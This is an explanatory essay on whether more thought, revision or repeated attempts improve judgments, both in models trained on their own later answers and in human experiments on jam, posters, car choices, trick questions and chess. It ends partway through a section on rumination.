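# When longer reflection makes judgments worse, and what that means for training models on their own later answers

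## How a model can be trained on its own later answers

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. If it answers a question and then works through the question again, the second answer often differs. Several training methods use this by letting the model work longer, then adjusting it to give its final answer straight away.

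Suppose pens cost £2 for three and someone asks a model the price of twelve. It answers £6, reworks the problem and settles on £8. Training the model on £8 improves it. But if the model had started with £8 and revised it to £6, the same procedure would train it on the wrong answer, unless a person or a program checked the sum. These methods therefore assume that later judgments, meaning the answers a person or model gives after more thought, revision or repeated attempts at the same question, are usually better than first answers. Experiments on people and on models give evidence both for and against this assumption.

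A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of the same model working under better conditions, such as more time or hints.

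### The loop and its four targets

Most of the methods share one loop:

1. The model gives a first answer to a question.
2. It does more work on the same question: a longer chain of thought, a revision, or many fresh attempts.
3. Some rule turns that work into a training target, the answer that training will make more likely.
4. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning teaches the model to give the target when it sees the question alone.
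5. The new model goes back to step 1.

Repeating this loop is called bootstrapping from later judgments. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a version for tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose rules they withheld from the model. The model makes an attempt, receives feedback from the puzzle, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Distillation then trains it to produce the second attempt from the original task, without the reflection. One small model, Qwen3-4B, reached a final reward of 0.87 on Sokoban, compared with 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning with about the same amount of computation. The gains were much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the model answers by searching for documents.

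*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes a similar step, in which a model learns to reproduce its revised action without the reflection that led to it. There is good reason to expect the later answer to be better in such cases. As *SRPO* (2026) explains, a reflection that the model writes after seeing the outcome contains information that was missing when it made the first decision. A model that only rereads its own answer to the pen question gets no new information.

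In step 3, the developer chooses a target. The simplest is the model's last answer. If the answers are quantities, such as distances or forecasts, the developer can average them. If the answers are short enough to match against one another, the developer can use a majority vote, which is the most frequent answer among many attempts by the same model. These targets all come from the model alone, so any mistake it makes consistently enters the training data. The developer can instead keep only answers that pass an external check, which does not depend on the model's own judgment, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. Shi and colleagues did this by distilling only the second attempts that earned a reward.

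### Iterated amplification and the person who thinks for a long time

In AI safety the premise goes back largely to iterated amplification, a training scheme that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed at OpenAI. They had in mind tasks that no person can judge directly, such as designing a city's transit system, where the real results take years to arrive. (The research organisation Ought made a related bet in *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project that trained models to predict the verdicts people reach after hours of research.)

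In one scheme, a human expert, H, gets help from several copies of the current model, X. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, the copies of X answer them, and the expert combines the results. X then learns to predict what the whole team would answer. As X improves, the team's answers improve, which gives X better answers to imitate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of this in which Amp(M) is a human answering questions with access to model M, and training repeatedly pushes M to imitate Amp(M).

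Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues thought this was easy to satisfy, since X still has something to learn even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. They also stressed a difference from game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which learn from their own slower search in much the same way but have the rules of the game to determine who won. Iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, so the only standard is the one implicit in how the expert combines the pieces.

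Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program standing in for the expert. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 worked decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that such a loop can be stable, but much weaker evidence that later answers are better in general, because the program broke problems up by sound methods and its most basic queries, such as whether two points are linked, always returned correct answers. The researchers said the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up messy real questions.

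Christiano had already described the ideal version of the scheme in a short 2016 post, republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In the post, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH. He thought it had plenty of problems but was the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". He did not know whether practical versions would be as capable as the models inside them, or whether they would keep reflecting the person's judgment.

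Both doubts came up in the comments under the post. Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions to pass down, might get from not knowing calculus to understanding general relativity. The commenter cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. cousin_it also asked what would stop the process from settling on a bad stable point, such as an answer that persuades each Hugh who reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out such outcomes.

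Alignment researchers later argued over whether many short consultations amount to one person thinking for a long time. One argument that they do used the example of someone choosing a home from hundreds of cities, who could either spend years inspecting every neighbourhood or send a clone to each and have other clones compare the reports. Critics replied that nobody in this arrangement thinks for long, so it works only on problems that split into small pieces and looks more like an enormous bureaucracy than a thinker. Defenders fairly readily gave up the claim that the two are literally equivalent. Their case required that a large team of non-experts could match an expert. The two sides argued much less about the long-thinking person, whose judgment both mostly took as the thing worth copying.

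### When revision pays: the flip arithmetic

For questions with a right answer, a little arithmetic gives the exact condition under which more thought helps. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. Revision can change that share in only two ways. A harmful flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a helpful flip turns a wrong answer into a right one. Let *h* be the rate of harmful flips among the right answers and *r* the rate of helpful flips among the wrong ones. After revision, *a*(1 − *h*) of the answers were right and have stayed right, and (1 − *a*)*r* were wrong and have become right, so

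later accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Subtracting *a* leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*. Revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ah*.

If *h* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.15, revision is three times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. But if the model first answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, revision spoils 40 right answers and repairs 30 wrong ones, so accuracy still falls from 0.80 to 0.79. If it first answers 500 correctly, revision spoils 25 and repairs 75, and accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

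*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the condition for revision to improve accuracy as *r* > *h* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers the model repairs, *h* is the share of right answers it spoils, and *a* is its first accuracy. The multiplier *a*/(1 − *a*) is 3 when first accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils more than one in nineteen of its right answers will become less accurate by revising, even if it repairs every error.

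Measured rates fit this pattern. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eleven models the same questions twice. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama3-8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it started at 93.6% accuracy and had very few errors to correct. It corrected 23.9% of them, and its accuracy fell to 92.1%.

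Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a wider comparison on 29 models with freely available weights. Revision without any new evidence lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Two of the cases make a neat pair, because the helpful flip rate was 35% in both:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Change in accuracy |
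|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 points |

The small model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate, but its accuracy still rose greatly because it had so few right answers to lose. Some of that gain may come from corrections to the form of an answer rather than its content. The model's first accuracy of 17.4% is very low for a benchmark on which the slightly older Llama of the same size used by Yang and colleagues scored 71%, and Zhang warns that answer formats and length limits can shift the counts.

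If the model revises repeatedly and the flip rates stay fixed, accuracy levels off when the two kinds of flip cancel, that is, when *ah* = (1 − *a*)*r*. Solving for *a* gives *r*/(*r* + *h*), which is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 in the worked example. Each round multiplies the remaining gap to that level by 1 − *h* − *r* = 0.8.

| Rounds of revision | Starting from 0.80 | Starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.550 |
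| 2 | 0.782 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.668 |
| 10 | 0.755 | 0.723 |

Yang's group derived the same limit in a second paper and tested it (Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*). They measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. Predicted and measured accuracy were close across eight models and eight datasets, and varying the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. The formula also shows why an external check matters so much. If a perfect check blocks every harmful flip, *h* is zero and the limit is 1, however rarely the model repairs an error.

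A training loop follows the same curve if each new model reproduces its targets exactly and the rates stay constant. Training on the last answer would then raise a weak model towards *r*/(*r* + *h*) and lower a strong one towards the same value.

However, Reitich found that these rates vary with the depth of an arithmetic problem, and that predictions from rates pooled over all depths were off by an average of about 7 percentage points for sets of problems of a single depth. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the best amount of thinking differed 7.5-fold between difficulty levels on a set of competition mathematics problems. The wording of the prompt also matters. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for mistakes, it corrected more errors but also changed far more right answers to wrong ones.

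The helpful flip rate, *r*, may fall as models become more capable. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared GPT-3.5, Claude and DeepSeek, and found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which a second look often catches, against 22% of DeepSeek's. More of DeepSeek's errors lay in how it set up the problem. After three rounds GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek had stalled at 20% after the first. The comparison covers only three models, and the explanation is a hypothesis. If it holds, each successful round of bootstrapping leaves fewer but harder errors, so first-answer accuracy rises while *r* falls. A training loop that helped for several rounds could then start to do harm, even if the procedure stays the same.

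Training can also improve these rates. The models in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) learned to revise less often than models using rival methods, and mainly on hard problems where the first attempt was likely to be wrong. They also ended up more accurate. A developer can tell which way a particular loop is heading by counting both kinds of flip, right to wrong and wrong to right, at every round on questions whose correct answers are known independently of the model. The change in overall accuracy gives only the difference between the two counts.

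## People who explain their preferences: the strawberry jam experiment

Counting flips requires known correct answers, and nobody has those for matters of taste. The most famous evidence that thinking can spoil a judgment comes from an experiment on people's taste in jam, so the experimenters had to use professional tasters' judgments as their standard.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks describe the procedure in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an essay in The MIT Press Reader. The experimenters chose five jams that the experts had rated from good to bad. After tasting them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about an unrelated decision, their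 choice of university major. Then everyone rated the jams.

The measure of agreement was a correlation between rankings, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.55 for the students who had not explained their tastes and 0.11 for those who had. For comparison, a ranking that reversed the experts' top three jams would score 0.6, and one that swapped the best jam with the second worst would score 0.1.

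In the second study, 243 students chose college courses, and their choices were compared with other students' evaluations of the courses. One group analysed its reasons for liking or disliking the courses. Another rated how much every attribute of every course mattered to the decision. Both groups' choices agreed less with the evaluations than the control group's did.

Wilson and Schooler proposed a different mechanism for each kind of introspection. Analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong features. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, give the example of someone who likes a Monet painting on sight. Asked why, the person finds it easiest to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject, and may then adopt the lower opinion that those reasons imply. (Memory for faces shows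 a similar effect, since people who describe a face in words remember it less well.)

Rating every attribute can instead lead people to see some good and some bad points in each option, so their overall judgments move towards the middle and they distinguish less between the best option and the rest. This doesn't seem to happen when people only analyse their reasons. Their ratings were as spread out as the control group's, but they ranked the options differently.

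### How much the jam result can bear

In The MIT Press Reader, Newell and Shanks raise several doubts about the jam study. The students' written reasons closely matched their ratings, so a student who praised a jam's fruitiness also rated it highly. They evidently knew what they were basing their ratings on, even if it led them to disagree with the experts. But they may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with what they had just written.

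Most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining their opinion of any of them. They had to remember the first jam after tasting four others, which could have pushed them towards features that were easy to recall. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed with the experts more. With so few students, this is weak evidence at most.

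Expert ratings are also a questionable standard, because a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't obviously made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues conceded this in 1993, writing that if people are happy with their choices, nobody has grounds for criticising them.

Neither study appears to have a published direct replication, which is surprising for a result this well known. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel restaged the jam procedure for a JoVE teaching video, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, but the video presents the original 1991 results, so the evidence for the jam finding still comes from 49 students.

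### The posters people came to regret

The 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues is better evidence because it avoids most of these problems. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman could take one home as a surprise gift.

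In the control group, 20 of 21 women took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. Part of the explanation is that the appeal of a humorous poster is easy to put into words. On average, the women listed 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, whereas the two counts were nearly equal for the paintings. The more favourable a woman's reasons were, the higher her ratings tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.93.

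About 25 days later, an experimenter who did not know which group each woman had been in phoned her. The experimenter asked whether she still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much she would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were now less satisfied with their posters than the control group, although they had liked them at least as much as the control group did when they chose them. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded from memory and the women went back to their usual way of looking at pictures.

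The poster study uses each woman's own later satisfaction as the standard, which answers the complaint about experts. The women could see the posters as they wrote their reasons, whereas the jam tasters had to rely on memory. The women were also under less pressure to look consistent, because the experimenter threw the written reasons away and they rated and chose in private. The remaining weakness is sample size. As the explanation predicts, the women who took humorous posters after giving reasons were the least happy, but the follow-up reached only six of them.

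The experiment complicates bootstrapping because it produced two later judgments, and they disagreed. The ratings people gave after writing their reasons departed from first impressions, but their verdicts three weeks later matched those first impressions. A training method that collected its targets right after people wrote their reasons would have taught a model to recommend more cat posters. Having people analyse their reasons more times might not have helped. Wilson and colleagues mention another study in which people who did so on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

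Explaining a preference should do harm only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the first reaction. Wilson and colleagues expected no harm with can openers, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one, and those are mostly the real reasons. Knowledge seems to protect people too. Among women who had taken few art courses, giving reasons lowered later satisfaction by 0.75 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.16 among those who had taken more, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Some first reactions deserve to change, and Wilson and colleagues name racial prejudice as a case where examining one's reasons could do good. In other experiments, having to justify an answer improved people's reasoning.

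### Whether distraction beats deliberation

Wilson and Schooler concluded from the jam study only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". People often cite the study as proof that too much thinking is bad, and some conclude that not thinking is better, but the design cannot support that larger claim. The control students spent the interval writing about their majors, so writing reasons may have hurt the students who did it, or the break may have helped the control group.

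An experiment by the psychologist Nalini Ambady included the missing comparisons. Participants rated other people immediately, after a delay, after a distraction or after reporting their reasons. Those who gave reasons were much less accurate than the other three groups, which were about equally accurate. In this case, stating reasons reduced accuracy and distraction did not improve it.

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made a larger claim in their unconscious thought theory, which holds that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, while unconscious thought has far more capacity and weighs facts better. Under this theory, a person facing a complicated choice should take in the information, do something else for a while and then decide.

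In the usual test, participants see facts about four imaginary cars one at a time, often in random order. One group then spends a few minutes on anagrams or another puzzle, while a second spends the same time thinking about the cars without seeing the facts again. Some experiments add a third group that chooses immediately. In a 2006 study in *Science*, 60% of the distracted participants chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated, which is the rate expected from random guessing among four cars.

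That figure is a reason to suspect the conditions under which people deliberated. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argue that for the theory to hold, distracted people must do better than both those who deliberate and those who choose immediately. Few experiments have shown both. If distracted people do better only than those who deliberate, the deliberators may have been worse off than they would be in ordinary life, because they had to recall some forty facts from memory. Many participants also seem to make up their minds while the facts are still appearing. Even a group of the theory's defenders found that 60% of their participants did.

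John Payne and colleagues let one group deliberate for as long as it liked. This group did as well as the distracted participants, and both groups did better than people who had to keep thinking for a fixed time.

Another objection is that the "best" car in the 2006 study was not necessarily the best one for each participant. The experimenters gave the number of cup holders the same weight as fuel economy, so a participant who cared about fuel economy and not about cup holders could choose sensibly and still count as wrong. Newell and his colleagues asked people how much each feature mattered to them and used the answers to work out each person's best car. Most participants chose that car, whether they had deliberated, done a puzzle first or chosen immediately.

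Usher and colleagues did find better choices after distraction than after careful thought. They asked participants beforehand how much each attribute mattered to them, and a computer used those weights to build a set of options for each person. Almost 70% of the distracted participants chose the option that was best by their own weights, against fewer than 30% of those who thought carefully. Newell and Shanks call this result compelling, but the study had no group that chose immediately, so it can't show that distraction improved the choices.

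Attempts to repeat the basic effect had little success. Acker found no clear advantage for distraction among 98 Australian students, and little evidence of one when he pooled 17 experiments (*New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, 2008). Supporters of the theory replied in 2011 with a larger pooled analysis, which found a small average benefit (0.218 on a standardised scale) that depended on details such as the type of puzzle and how long people deliberated. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn then ran four experiments under conditions that were supposed to favour the effect and did not find it (*The unconscious thought advantage*, 2012).

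Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) ran the largest test, in *On making the right choice*. They kept the favourable conditions and recruited 399 students, each of whom made one choice after deliberating and one after three minutes of word-search puzzles. Each choice was between four cars or four apartments with twelve features each, and the best option had nine good features. Distraction gave no advantage, as about 60% of participants chose the best option whether they had deliberated or done puzzles. The team also pooled the earlier studies and found that only small ones had produced positive results.

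Small experiments can produce large gaps by chance. Suppose 60% of people choose the best car whatever they do beforehand. With 25 people in each group, chance alone will produce a gap of 27 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. With 399 choices in each group, the corresponding gap is about 7 points. If journals mostly publish the experiments that found a gap, a collection of small studies can appear to support an effect that doesn't exist.

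Nieuwenstein and colleagues also scored choices by counting good features, so the objection about weights applies to their study. But they found no advantage on the same measure that had produced the original claim, and disputing the weights does not restore that result.

Deliberation can also help a lot when people have relevant knowledge and a sound procedure. In an experiment by Mamede and colleagues, reviewed by Newell and Shanks, expert doctors who worked through complex cases with a structured diagnostic tool were 50% more accurate than when they diagnosed immediately. Novice doctors became less accurate after the same exercise, just as reflecting on the posters did the most harm to the people who knew least.

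### Deliberation and consistent preferences

A judgment can also get worse by becoming less stable. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) had students rate the same items twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart, and measured how far the two ratings differed. They told some students to think hard and find clear reasons before each rating, and others to go with their first impression. The rating scale spanned 50 points, and a higher score in the table means the ratings were less consistent.

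| Items | Students | Difference after deliberating | Difference after a quick judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

Deliberating made ratings less consistent, except for the simplest apartments, where there was little to weigh up. In a fifth experiment, students who judged Chinese characters on symmetry alone were more consistent than those who considered five features. Half the paintings came from New York's Museum of Modern Art and half from Boston's Museum of Bad Art, and deliberating did not make students better at telling good from bad.

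The jellybean experiment also had a group that received no instructions about how to think. It scored 3.44, close to the score of the students who judged quickly. So going with a first impression had no detectable benefit over receiving no instructions, and the instruction to deliberate caused the harm. Because that instruction asked for reasons, the result fits the poster study better than it fits unconscious thought theory.

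The evidence is fairly thin. "Deliberating" over a Chinese character meant spending 4.6 seconds on it instead of 2.4, which is far from careful reflection. The main results are also all close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06. Five experiments on a real and sizeable effect would normally produce some much clearer results.

If the effect is real, though, it matters for the choice of training target. Inconsistent ratings of this kind scatter around a typical value, so a developer could reduce the problem by averaging several of them. Averaging would not have helped with the posters, because giving reasons moved many people's preferences in the same direction.

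## Extra thinking time and rumination in people

Testing whether extra thought helps is easier when questions have correct answers, unlike questions about which poster or jam is better. For its project on predicting slow judgments, Ought worked with researchers at the University of Oxford to collect about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people on questions with correct answers (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*).

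The volunteers worked on two tasks. In one, they estimated quantities without looking anything up, giving, for example, the probability that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they used a search engine to judge whether statements by US politicians and journalists were true, with professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key. They answered each question three times. On the estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to change it and a further 180 seconds to reach a slow judgment. For the political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

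The fast judgments were meant to save money. If finding the errors in a video lecture takes five hours of checking, millions of such verdicts would cost too much. A viewer's impression after 30 seconds costs almost nothing, and sometimes it agrees with the careful verdict. A model that learned when the two agree might need only a few slow judgments alongside many fast ones.

The model had to predict the probability that a particular person would give at the end of the slow period, whether or not that answer was right. Evans and colleagues scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the ones people gave, so a lower score is better. On the estimation questions, predicting 50% every time scored 0.138 and the best method scored 0.098. When the researchers hid the slow judgments for 97% of the cases in the training data,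 the same method scored 0.114, keeping about 60% of its advantage over predicting 50% every time.

The slow judgments were probably easy to predict because they differed so little from the fast ones. They were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less. The best prediction method relied on other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering, so it would have been useless on a question that nobody had answered yet. The researchers had hoped that models would learn who was good at what, but half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer per task, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. They concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground.

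Another of their results bears on whether slow judgments make good training targets. They tested an imaginary predictor that knew the right answers and assumed everyone would give them with complete confidence. Its error equals the average squared distance between people's slow judgments and the truth, which was 0.216 on the estimation questions and 0.242 on the political statements. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. After up to eight minutes with a search engine, the volunteers' probabilities were barely better than that by this measure, and a model that imitated them perfectly would have done no better than they did.

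The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and extra time seems to have produced some. Many people started at 50% and then moved towards certainty one way or the other. Those who were confident from the start were less likely to change their minds, so a confident error made in the first 15 seconds had a good chance of remaining after the next four minutes.

### Waiting, justifying and knowing the rule

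The volunteers in that study decided for themselves how to use their time. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) compared several ways of getting people to reflect. In the study, 1,748 people in the UK answered four trick questions from a standard test of reflection. In one, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are now in. Many people answer "first", but the right answer is "second".

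The researchers randomly assigned people to seven groups. The table leaves out a second control group, which did a neutral writing task and scored about the same as the untreated group. The effect size *d* is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What people did | Average seconds on the four questions | Difference from the untreated group (*d*) |
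|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 75 | |
| Thought for at least 20 seconds per question | 91 | 0.05 |
| First described a time when careful reasoning paid off | 72 | 0.05 |
| Wrote a justification for each answer | 250 | 0.47 |
| First took a short training in three common biases | 82 | 0.52 |
| Took the training and wrote justifications | 221 | 0.54 |

The two differences of 0.05 are too small to tell apart from zero. The 20-second rule may have failed partly because 44.7% of the people in that group broke it at least once. But the rule was also a weak test of extra time, because the untreated group already spent about 19 seconds per question on average.

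The training result is more informative. Trained participants spent only seven seconds longer on the whole test than the untreated group, but scored about half a standard deviation higher. They had spent extra time before the test learning about errors such as the one in the question "How many of each animal did Moses take on the ark?" (it was Noah). Isler and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have made people better at trick questions rather than more reflective in general.

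Writing justifications also helped, although giving reasons had made the jam tasters agree less with the experts. This is probably because the questions are of different kinds. The errors on this test come largely from careless reading, and someone who has to explain why overtaking the second runner puts them in first place has a good chance of noticing that it puts them in second. Someone explaining why they prefer one jam to another has nothing comparable to check the explanation against.

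Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, asked whether telling people to think slowly improves their answers or telling them to think fast makes their answers worse. Many earlier experiments had found that people do better when told to think slowly than when told to think fast, but most of them had no group left to work at its own pace, so they couldn't separate the two effects. The researchers gave 1,706 people twelve problems on which intuition often misleads. In the best known, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and most rate it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

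| Instruction | Typical seconds per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 25 | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer, taking as long as you want | 33 | 58.9% |
| The same, with a possible $0.50 bonus for a correct answer | 35 | 60.6% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 41 | 61.6% |

Haste lowered scores by 6.7 percentage points, and that result held up in every analysis. The gain of 2.7 points from reflection was statistically significant in only one of the five main analyses, and barely so (p = 0.049). The gain shrank further once the researchers allowed for a small difference between the groups in what people already knew.

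A fifth group answered every problem twice, first on instinct and then after reflection. Their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, about the same as the 58.9% achieved by people who answered once at their own pace. Reflection had only made up for rushing the first answer, so the rise alone is a misleading measure of its benefit. A developer could similarly overestimate the value of a model's long reasoning by comparing it with an artificially hurried answer.

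Knowing the relevant rule mattered far more than pace. At least a day before the main test, Lawson and colleagues gave everyone easy versions of the same problems, without the misleading stories. In one easy version of the Linda problem, people judged whether a car is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. In the group with no special instructions, people who got neither easy version right solved 26.5% of the matching hard problems, while those who got both right solved 68.5%. The researchers thought reflection might at least help people who knew the rule, but the instruction to reflect helped them no more than anyone else. Perhaps they were already applying the rule when they worked at their own pace.

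Higher stakes don't seem to change this much. Lawson and colleagues review an experiment by Enke and colleagues in Nairobi, in which people could earn a month's salary for correct answers. They took about 40% longer but solved hardly any more problems on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of puzzles that need only simple arithmetic, the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people can add and subtract, so extra effort could help there.

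Being made to take longer can also irritate people, even when it doesn't make them less accurate. Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2024), in *Cognitive Load In Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff*, showed people grids of black and white squares and asked whether more than half were black. One group of 55 could answer at once, while another group of 60 had to wait 2.5 seconds each time for the buttons to appear. On the harder grids, the first group was right 83.3% of the time and the second 82.6%. The people who had to wait rated their workload higher, at 37 against 29 on a 100-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). They were clearly more irritated, at 37 against 20. The wait gave them no new information, because most people take in about as much from a glance at such a grid as they ever will. Some may have just waited for the buttons rather than kept thinking.

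### Chess moves before and after deliberation

Chess gives the best evidence that longer thought can improve a judgment, because a player can use the extra time to work out the opponent's reply to a move and discover that the move loses a piece. Chess programs are also far stronger than any human player, so researchers can use them to judge players' moves.

Moxley and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, gave chess players five minutes per position to find the best move while thinking aloud. A computer then scored the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that the final moves were better than the first ones, especially in difficult positions, for both strong tournament players (average rating 2194)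 and weaker ones (1836). On this scale, beginners score under 1000 and grandmasters over 2500.

The players also seem to have known when to reconsider. The stronger players stuck with their first move 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. For the weaker players, the figures were 50% and 25%. So the stronger players revised least where their first idea was most likely to be good, which keeps harmful changes rare.

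However, the first moves in this experiment came after some thought. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, point out that players usually spend a couple of minutes studying a position before they propose a move. They also note that the quality of the first move explained only 7.8% of the differences in skill between players, and the quality of the final move 15.2%, which is low compared with earlier research. In their own experiment, they gave 63 players, some of them among the best in the world, five seconds to look at a position before judging who was winning and by how much. A player's rating accounted for 44% of the variation in the accuracy of these judgments, which shows how much a strong player can take in without a long search.

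Even chess grandmasters play worse when they have to hurry. Vidulich and Tsang compared games by 20 grandmasters in two kinds of tournament, one allowing about three minutes per move and the other 7.5 seconds. They measured how far each move fell short of the computer's choice, in units worth about a pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 to 0.38 in the fast games, a very large effect (*d* = 1.30), and 18 of the 20 players did worse. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that lower-rated players were especially vulnerable to time pressure in positions that depend on short-term calculation.

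Records of ordinary games seem at first to contradict this. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that slower moves were worse. In games with the longest time limits, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance that it was the best available. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result does not simply reflect weaker players being slower.

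The likely explanation is that players take longer when they are in trouble. Sunde and colleagues favour this explanation, although the pattern persisted after they controlled for several measures of how hard each position was. No computer measure can fully capture how hard a position feels to the person playing it. Russek et al. (2025) also found that players think longer in positions where further calculation is more useful, so a player who makes a mistake after a long think might have done even worse with less time.

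This matters for anyone who selects training data by thinking time. If the hardest questions take longest, longer deliberation will be correlated with wrong answers even if it improves every answer. To find out whether the extra time helped, a researcher has to compare early and late answers to the same question, as Moxley and colleagues did, or assign thinking time at random.

### Rumination and low mood

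Chess players who think for longer usually consider new possibilities, but people who ruminate keep returning to the same problem and their feelings about it without making progress. The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema argued that this habit prolongs depression, and she and Sonja Lyubomirsky tested whether it also makes people worse at solving problems.

Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema (1995), in *Effects of self-focused rumination on negative thinking and interpersonal problem solving*, ran three experiments with students. Some students were dysphoric, meaning they scored high on a questionnaire about depression symptoms, and others were not. For eight minutes, half of each group followed written prompts to think about themselves, such as what their feelings might mean and why they had turned out the way they had. The other half pictured things unrelated to themselves, such as clouds forming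 in the sky. None of the prompts told students to think sad thoughts.

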